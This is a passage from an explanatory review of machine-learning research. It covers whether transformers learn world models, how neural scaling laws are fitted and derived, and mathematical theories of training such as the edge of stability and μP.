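Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

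To find out whether the model had learned anything like Newton's physics, the researchers gave it new tasks with very few examples. A few examples never determine the remaining answers, so a learner has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, called its inductive bias. In Newton's physics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the model organises orbits by that state, it should treat orbits in similar states alike on any new task.

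Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, using a different simple function of the true state to generate the answers in each set. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true state, so the search didn't cause the errors.

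One objection is that the orbits barely contain the information the test requires. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass has almost no effect on its path, yet the force depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They also supplied two of the answers for each system, from which the model could have inferred a missing constant, but the formula still came out wrong.

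Another reply is that the model failed because of how it was built. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gives each bin a separate token, with no information about which bins are neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this prevents the model from fully forming a proper map of space. It identifies three built-in assumptions that fix the failures, the first being that space is smooth. It also reports that which world model the network learns depends on how much of the past trajectory it can use. If so, the orbit test refutes the claim that accurate prediction always produces Newton's physics, but not the claim that a network of this kind can learn it.

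Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. They scored how consistently a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gave the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of one with no earlier training on Othello. When they trained models to output the board, the models often got it wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models group boards by which moves are legal.

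This is compatible with the experiments of Li and colleagues. A model may encode the whole board, while a short round of new training draws on something easier to use in the activations, such as the set of legal moves. The taxi model supports this reading. Beckmann and colleagues found that it represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly but still keeps them distinct. The grouping even helps, because a model that confuses two similar intersections will usually still make a legal turn.

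Anyone who claims that a model has a world model therefore has to specify whether they mean that the model can apply it to new tasks. If they do, the orbit result shows that the claim is false for the model tested. The two-part definition doesn't cover new tasks, so the orbit result can't refute a claim based on that definition.

### A pattern predicted before anyone looked

In all these experiments, researchers decided what to look for by thinking about the game or the map. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates what should be found, using the mathematics of an ideal observer who knows how a machine works, watches its output, and keeps track of which state the machine is probably in.

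Take a machine that repeats three steps forever: it prints 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each step a one-third chance of coming next. If the machine prints 1, that was either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed step always prints 1 and the random step does so only half the time, so the fixed step is twice as likely. The observer's beliefs then develop as follows:

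| Output so far | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The next token is equally uncertain after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but the observer's beliefs differ and lead to different predictions later in the sequence. An observer who kept only the odds for the next token would lose information needed to predict the tokens after it.

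Each belief about three steps consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For another three-state machine, which prints A, B or C, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only on this machine's output would contain the same fractal. They looked for the flat slice through the transformer's 64-dimensional activations that best matched the predicted points, and found the fractal there.

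A search for the best match might find a fractal in anything, so the researchers fitted the slice on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, where the pattern held. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and texts, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

For a second machine, many beliefs give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later tokens. If the transformer kept only the information it needed to predict the next token, its activations for those beliefs should be similar. Instead, distances between activations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) and only loosely followed differences in next-token odds (R² of 0.31).

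This is stronger evidence than a successful probe. Researchers choose which property to probe for, and if they don't find it, they can try another property or a more powerful probe, as Li and colleagues did when linear probes failed. The final success may well be real, but a failure would have refuted little. Shai and colleagues had much less room to adjust. Once they had picked a machine, the mathematics fixed the position of every point, and few people would have expected a fractal without the theory. They still had some freedom, since the second machine's pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all layers, which their theory allows but doesn't require.

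They didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs, so their result meets only the first condition of the definition. The result also comes from machines with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than a network has, so a language model would have to compress them. For large models, the theory is risky again only when it predicts what this compression will discard.

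### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single task, and work on larger models has given mixed results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and finding similar features across models. This extends the Othello result to models built for ordinary language, but the evidence is still limited to the game.

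Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested general-purpose models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and not after the other. It scored only 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency. GPT-4 could therefore reach the right answer without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible.

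The planet model's small size may not explain why it failed to learn Newton's law. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* reports that it is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, but that o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced strange force laws when Vafa and colleagues gave them orbital data in a prompt. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text, but they evidently did not connect it with the data. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

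That failure resembles a 2026 result that Beckmann and colleagues cite. Lepori and colleagues found that language models can form a representation from the text in a prompt and still sometimes fail to use it. The lack of a world model would be the wrong explanation for such an error, because the model would have the information but not apply it.

The distinction between encoding information and using it could also help explain Feldstein's complaint that assistants lose track of who contributed which idea. Suppose an assistant credits an idea to the wrong person. If the model doesn't encode who said what, a probe for the speaker should do no better than it does on an untrained network. If the model encodes the speaker but doesn't use that information, the probe should still identify the right person, and strengthening the signal should correct the answer, as it often did for the lost taxi.

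## Scaling laws and the attempt to derive them

Scaling laws describe how far a language model's loss falls when developers train a larger model or use more text. They have yielded some of the most precise predictions about language models, and researchers are now trying to derive the laws from the statistics of text.

### The form of the laws

In a power law, each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss follows such laws. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource held a model back, its loss L was close to one of these formulas:

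L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, excluding those that store a vector for each token in the vocabulary. D is the number of training tokens. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, assuming the developer divides it optimally between a larger model and more text. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants that have no deeper meaning, because they change with the tokenizer. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%.

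The laws also imply that the arrangement of the weights hardly matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

These formulas can't hold indefinitely, because they let the loss approach zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and combined size and data in one formula:

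L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since writers always have some choice of what to write next. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. Researchers find A, B, E, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 runs, with models of up to 16 billion weights.

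### How the second study corrected the first

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. They predicted that a model about a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better with the same compute. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

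The formula shows where the gain comes from. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted it to the original runs, using data that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) had partly reconstructed. They obtained E = 1.817, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367, which give these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
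| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher was already so large that most of its avoidable loss came from too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, and the loss drops as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than the same model would have reached in a shorter run with a schedule fitted to its length, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

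Barkeshli and colleagues later found another cause by training small two-layer models without changing the schedule. When they left the weights that store token vectors out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.74, close to the earlier exponent of 0.73. When they counted those weights, the best model size and amount of training text grew at nearly equal rates, as in the 2022 result. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from an auxiliary assumption about which weights to count.

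### A forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the final loss of GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is compute, c is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, and b is negative because the loss falls with more compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any of its partial results, and measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. According to the report, the forecast was highly accurate.

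This prediction was risky because a small error in the slope grows large over a factor of 10,000. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the timing, since it published the forecast together with the result.

If the prediction had failed, OpenAI could also have blamed a fault in the training, because the report applies the law to "properly-trained" models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show how much that condition matters. They trained models of 4 to 34 million weights with many different settings, such as the learning rate, and fitted a law to the best results at each size. With 4 settings per size, they saw no law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million weights.

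Failing to find a scaling law in small models is therefore weak evidence against scaling laws unless the researchers searched thoroughly for good settings. But they can test whether poor tuning explains the failure by trying more settings and seeing whether the law appears.

### Why this is not yet an explanation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) classes scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's as empirical laws. They don't explain why the loss follows a power law rather than some other curve, or why an exponent is 0.05 rather than 0.5. Researchers have to train a new series of models to find the exponents for a different kind of text.

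A flexible formula can fit almost anything, so a power law should be compared with rival curves. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both power laws and exponential curves to their measurements. For the effect of the amount of data, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller.

The exponents are less certain. Leaving out the floor can make them too low by more than a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all published studies get an exponent for compute near 0.05 when they fit no floor, whereas a formula with a floor gives about 0.154. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the exponents change with the range of model and data sizes used in the fit. Anyone who claims to derive the exponent must therefore specify which fit it should match.

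### From the statistics of text to an exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a text. Their theory covers models large enough and trained long enough that only the amount of text limits their performance. Its central idea is that a model trained on more text can use words further back.

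They begin with correlations between tokens. "Bark" turns up a few tokens after "dog" more often than chance would produce, but much further on the excess is tiny. Cagnetta and colleagues measured such excesses for all pairs of tokens at each distance n, and took the strongest pattern in the resulting table as the strength of the correlation. It fades roughly as a power of distance:

correlation strength ∝ n^−β

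This β has nothing to do with the β in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

In a limited text, some tokens also occur near each other by accident. The size of these accidental correlations shrinks as 1/√D, where D is again the number of training tokens. A model can learn from a real correlation only if it stands out from the accidental ones, so n^−β has to be larger than a constant times 1/√D. Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which earlier tokens are still useful, which the paper calls the prediction horizon:

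n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much the earlier tokens help. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the n tokens before it. As n grows, H_n falls towards a floor, H_∞:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

If a model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its remaining excess loss comes from what lies beyond it. Putting n* in place of n then gives the scaling law:

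L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

When γ is large, uncertainty falls quickly as context grows, so each extension of the horizon improves prediction more. Extending the horizon takes more text when β is large, because correlations fade quickly.

### How well the prediction matched

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, the simple children's stories that Nguyen also used, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of their models resembled GPT-2 and had about 98 million weights, though those for WikiText had up to 600 million. For each amount of training text, they checked whether a larger model did better, to make sure that model size wasn't limiting the results.

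| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from token counts | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, from trained models | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth of the horizon with 10 times the text | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall in excess loss with 10 times the text | 35% | 28% |
| Observed exponent, first 5 data points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
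| Observed exponent, most data points used | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, the 35% fall follows from an exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185, since 10^−0.185 = 0.65. The observed exponents are given as 95% intervals from fits to the losses of trained models, using at most 12 points for TinyStories and 8 for WikiText.

The match is good, but TinyStories is a stricter test than WikiText. For WikiText, β is so uncertain that any exponent from 0.116 to 0.166 would have counted as a success. For TinyStories, the predicted range is narrower, from 0.172 to 0.198, and the observed exponent falls as the fit includes larger amounts of text. When the fit uses 12 points, the exponent only just overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some departure like this, because the formula should fail once the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read.

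The theory also makes a prediction about whole curves, which is harder to match by chance. Each curve shows, for one value of n, how the loss on tokens predicted from exactly n earlier tokens changes with the amount of training text. The curves are initially far apart, but the theory predicts that they will fall onto a single curve if the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did so for both texts, and the agreement became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its error range.

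Models built like Meta's LLaMA and trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. That value would give an exponent of 0.25, but the models' overall loss still fitted 0.185. Two tests of the same theory therefore support different values of β for this type of network, and Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain why.

They also checked the assumption that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon. For distances of up to 12 tokens, the avoidable part of the loss fell faster than the overall scaling law. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models, which should improve more slowly with data. For the deep networks it covers, the theory implies that a better design can lower the loss but can't change the exponent on a given text. A design for such networks that produced a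 clearly steeper curve would count against the theory.

### An input that comes from trained models

Cagnetta and colleagues say their formula has no free parameters, and they didn't adjust β or γ to match the learning curves. But only β comes from counting tokens. The number of possible contexts grows so fast with length that they couldn't calculate H_n by counting, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, using the largest amount of text available.

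The test still isn't circular, because they measured γ by holding the amount of text fixed and varying the context, and then predicted what happens when the amount of text varies. The learning curves could have had a different slope from the predicted one. But a developer can't yet use the procedure to predict the exponent for a new text before anyone trains a model on it.

A more serious worry is that γ might reflect what transformers can extract from a text rather than a property of the text. The TinyStories results are evidence against this. Several kinds of transformer gave consistent values of γ. The curves also agreed for Mamba, a network without attention, and for the infini-gram method, which only counts matching sequences. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ rests on only three points.

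The fits also appear to leave out the floor, which Barkeshli and colleagues warn against doing. Both γ and the observed exponent come from straight lines fitted to the loss on logarithmic scales, so both are too low if the true floor is well above zero. The match between them could survive, because the same floor flattens both lines, but 0.185 would then describe the tested range and not the law for the loss above the floor.

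In a stricter test, researchers would estimate γ with one kind of model, publish the predicted exponent, and only then train a different kind of model on increasing amounts of the same text.

The tests also cover only short distances. Even with the most training text, the horizon was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, correlations beyond about 32 tokens follow a different power law from those at shorter distances. If the theory is right, the learning curve should change slope when the horizon passes that point, which a larger experiment could check. The theory doesn't predict the exponent for model size or the loss itself.

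### Rival explanations

Power laws are common, and several mechanisms can produce them. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that these frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it is needed. A model that has learned the K most common skills then has a remaining loss proportional to K^−a.

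This account can link the exponents for size and data. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, K grows in proportion to N, and the size exponent is a. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, K grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the data exponent is a/(1+a). The refitted size exponent of 0.347 would then imply a data exponent of 0.26, but the refit gave 0.367. This counts against the simplest version of the account, but not against a version in which rare skills take up more weights than common ones.

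Liu, Liu and Gore instead start from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions (*Superposition yields robust neural scaling*, 2025). The features overlap and interfere with one another. A wider network has more dimensions, so the features interfere less and the loss falls. As Cagnetta and colleagues note, this can produce a power law even if the features of the data don't follow one. Because the theory concerns network width, it may explain the exponent for model size while a different theory explains the one for data.

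Barkeshli and colleagues challenge all explanations that require power laws in the data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links and generated "texts" by moving from point to point, with every link out of a point equally likely. The loss of small transformers trained on these texts followed a power law even though nothing in the texts does, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data.

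Their result shows that a power law alone is no evidence for a growing horizon, or for skills that differ in frequency. In a random walk, only the current point helps predict the next, so a longer horizon doesn't help and the loss must fall for some other reason, such as better estimates of the links. This doesn't refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which has more support than a power law alone because it also predicts the value of the exponent and the collapse of the curves.

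Barkeshli and colleagues suggest, without offering a full mechanism, that larger models may be easier to train because good solutions take up more of the space that training searches. They also trained models on text ranging from simplified English, in which each token depends only on the one before, to real web pages. As the text became more complex, the scaling exponent for model size fell, while the exponent for data stayed at around 0.5. Any complete theory would have to reproduce both results.

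Since researchers can make training texts to order, they could separate these accounts by changing one supposed cause at a time:

| Proposed cause | Change to make | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More text extends the usable context | Shuffle the sentences of a text and measure β and γ again | The data exponent doesn't move to the new γ/(2β) |
| Models learn skills in order of frequency | Change how often each skill is needed | The exponents stay the same |
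| Features interfere less in wider networks | Train networks in which features can't overlap | The loss follows the same law for size |

### From loss to abilities

We can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do, because most of the tokens that count towards the loss have little to do with any given task. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they called an ability emergent if models perform at chance on a task until they reach a certain scale, and well above chance after that.

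Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, steady progress on single tokens turns into a late jump in the score:

| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

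This explanation is testable. If it's right, a measure that gives credit for partial progress, such as the probability of each correct token, should improve smoothly where accuracy jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues found this smooth improvement for the abilities they examined. The jump in accuracy still matters to a user who needs the whole answer to be correct, but it would be predictable.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that extrapolating performance on tasks is still difficult, even with carefully chosen measures. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite tasks on which improvement remains sudden. They also checked how often task scores can be predicted from pretraining loss. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, 18 (39%) had scores that rose in a simple, regular way as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated,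 fell, rose and then fell, or showed no trend.

Small changes in method could also change the result. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code.

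The 39% comes from a single set of experiments, so the share could differ for other tasks or larger models. Some of the failures may also be due to poor data. On one yes-or-no test, for example, a trend was missing only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. But the count refutes the assumption that a law for the loss automatically provides a law for each task.

It may still be true that models trained on the same text have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when they differ in size, design or tokenizer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported this weaker claim as a finding in 2025, and Lourie and colleagues rely on it. The reversals between training collections don't contradict it, because those models had trained on different texts. The claim doesn't predict how good a model will be at arithmetic when it reaches a given loss. But a single well-documented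 pair of models with the same training text and loss that clearly differed in arithmetic would refute it.

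## A mathematical theory of training

Scaling laws are one part of a larger programme. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a mathematical theory of how neural networks train is emerging, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". The theory would predict aggregate quantities such as the loss without tracking individual weights, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. It would also predict what happens on average, whereas older theory mostly proved limits on the worst case.

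Researchers in this field have an unusual advantage, because people wrote the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step. What stands in the way, according to Simon and colleagues, is that billions of weights interact. They offer five lines of evidence that theorists can cope with this:

- simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly;
- limits, such as infinite width, in which large networks become easier to analyse;
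- simple empirical laws, such as the scaling laws;
- theories of the settings that developers choose before training;
- regularities that recur across different networks and data.

They also list seven properties that the finished theory should have. It should be:

1. fundamental, so that every assumption eventually follows from a basic description of training;
2. mathematical, with unambiguous statements about quantities;
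3. predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check;
4. comprehensive, covering the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one picture, though not in every detail;
5. intuitive, so that it makes deep learning less mysterious;
6. useful, for example by reducing trial and error over settings, helping people design training data and supporting work on AI safety;
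7. humble, which means explicit about where it stops working.

The last property matters a lot for falsifiability. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down in many small or specially constructed cases. This expectation is reasonable, but a defender of the theory could use it to dismiss any failure unless the theory specifies those cases beforehand.

In two of the programme's best results, a short calculation gave numbers that researchers could compare with real training runs.

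### When a training step is too long

Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, measures the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a step downhill. For a single weight w and a learning rate η, the rule is:

new w = w − η × slope

Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, ½·a·w², with its lowest point at w = 0. The number a is the curvature, which is large for a narrow, steep bowl. The slope at w is a·w, so the rule becomes:

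new w = (1 − ηa) · w

Each step multiplies w by the same number. If that number lies between −1 and 1, w shrinks towards the bottom of the bowl. If a is greater than 2/η, the number is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the opposite side. Here is what happens in a bowl with a curvature of 20, starting from w = 1:

| | η = 0.09 | η = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest stable curvature, 2/η | 22.2 | 18.2 |
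| Multiplier, 1 − ηa | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| w after 1 step | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| w after 2 steps | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| w after 10 steps | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| Loss after 10 steps (10 at the start) | 0.12 | 383 |

A small increase in the learning rate η can make the loss grow without bound instead of falling steadily. A real network has many weights, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. The largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. Textbook analyses therefore assumed that when training works, the sharpness stays below 2/η and the loss falls at every step.

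### What real networks do

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that this assumption is usually false. They computed every step from the full training set. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reached 2/η, or 200. The weights then swung back and forth more and more widely, as they would in the bowl, and the loss jumped.

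The network's training recovered and the loss kept falling, though unevenly, whereas in a bowl the weights would have kept diverging. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, a state the researchers named the edge of stability. They found it in eleven networks that classified small images and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

They also lowered the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again, and stopped only when it reached the new limit. A further test used momentum, a common variant in which each step carries over a fraction m of the previous one. The calculation for a bowl then gives a different limit:

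highest stable curvature = (2 + 2m) / η

With η = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the limit is 300 instead of 200. Yurii Nesterov's form of momentum has a limit of 150 with the same settings. In the experiments, the sharpness rose to the limit calculated for each method and levelled off there. This is better evidence than the original finding alone, because we would not expect a rule that fit ordinary gradient descent by coincidence to give the right values for the other two methods.

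Developers could avoid the edge of stability by taking tiny steps, but training would then take many more of them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that one image network would need at least 16,622 steps to train stably. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The rule has exceptions. Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so it may never reach the limit. With the loss that language models use, sharpness typically drops again at the end of training. A network that trained successfully while its sharpness stayed far above 2/η would contradict the rule.

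A larger restriction is that the precise law applies only when each step uses the full training set, which developers of language models almost never do. They use small random batches, and the sharpness then doesn't settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the settings. Higher learning rates still lead to lower sharpness, but this is a much weaker prediction.

### Why the sharpness stops rising

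The bowl explains why training becomes unstable when the curvature reaches 2/η, but not why it recovers. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains the recovery by the way the curvature changes from point to point.

The loss can be pictured as a valley that is narrow in some places and wide in others. If x is the distance from the valley floor and S is the sharpness at that point along the valley, being off the floor adds ½·S·x² to the loss. On the floor, x is zero, so S has no effect. But when the weights bounce between the walls, x is large, and moving to a wider part of the valley, where S is lower, reduces the loss. Gradient descent therefore drifts towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of x.

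Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, the two quantities change like this at each step:

new x ≈ −(1 + ηy) · x

new y ≈ y + η · (p − r·x²/2)

Here p measures how strongly training raises the sharpness, and r measures how strongly the swings lower it. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once x² exceeds 2p/r, the sharpness starts to fall, and when y becomes negative, the swings shrink. The equations resemble those for populations of foxes and rabbits, in which more rabbits feed more foxes, which then reduce the number of rabbits. The swings correspond to the foxes and the sharpness to the rabbits.

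Damian and colleagues compared a fuller version of these equations with the training of two small image networks and a two-layer transformer. The equations closely tracked the loss and the sharpness, and the swings settled at about the predicted size. One of the theory's assumptions failed in some other experiments, especially those with a different loss function. The researchers then derived a more general version, which also tracked those runs. Their analysis covers only one unstable direction at a time, and training looks much more chaotic when there are several. The analysis also assumes that training raises the sharpness. Simon and colleagues list why this happens as one of the field's open problems.

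*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation predicted the averaged loss curves of several kinds of network with high accuracy. The approach also worked for RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight and is closely related to Adam, the method used to train many language models. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the equation comes from its match with experiments. These tests, too, used the full training set at every step.

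Following the smooth path still requires computing slopes of the loss from the network and its data all along it, so the equation doesn't let a developer calculate the result without a training run. It does explain what the learning rate does, which is to limit the sharpness of the places that training can reach.

### Settings that carry over to larger models

Training a very large model is too expensive to repeat for dozens of learning rates. With standard methods, copying the best settings from a small model to a large one often fails. When researchers widened a simple image network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten.

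The theory of very wide networks explains why. Each unit in a network adds up inputs from the layer below, so each unit in a wider network adds up more numbers. If n numbers are random and independent, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1, their sum has a typical size of √n. If training has given them the same sign, the sum grows in proportion to n. A setting that keeps the total reasonable at one width can therefore make it far too large at another.

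A network with one input x shows the problem after a single step. It has n hidden units with first-layer weights u and second-layer weights v, and its output is:

output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) · x

In the standard set-up, each u starts with a typical size of 1 and each v with a typical size of 1/√n. The slope for each v depends on its u, and the slope for each u depends on its v, so one step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ is a number that depends on the example and the error. The new output includes the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x, which is about θnx, or 100θx with 100 units and 10,000θx with 10,000 units.

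A lower learning rate for the whole network would keep the output under control, but other parts, such as the vectors that represent tokens in a transformer, would then hardly learn. The remedy is to scale the layers differently. In this small network, each v starts at a typical size of 1/n, its learning rate is 1/n, and the learning rate for u is n. Each of the two main changes to the output is then about θx, whatever the width.

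Yang and Hu worked out in 2021 how to do this for networks in general. They found that as width grows without limit, every workable scaling either leaves the activations inside the network almost as they were at the start or changes them so that the network learns new internal features. They called the scaling that lets every layer learn as much as it can without making training unstable the maximal update parameterization, or μP. With Adam, for instance, making a transformer 16 times as wide means dividing the learning rate of its hidden layers by 16 and keeping the learning rate of its token vectors the same.

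The theory predicts that with these adjustments, the best settings for a narrow network will be nearly the best for a wide one. If the best learning rate kept changing as the network got wider, that would count against the theory.

### Testing the transfer on transformers

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this prediction. In small transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as width increased, whereas under the standard scaling it changed considerably.

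The researchers then tried it on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. They tested 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights and copied the best one to BERT-large. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with settings that other developers had already tuned. When the researchers copied settings this way under the standard scaling, training failed.

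Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, for which they tuned a model 168 times smaller. The search took 7% as much computation as the full training run. The resulting model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. Better settings may not account for the whole difference, because the rerun computed with lower numerical precision and it mistakenly used a different form of attention. The new model did worse on one test when the prompt included several worked examples.

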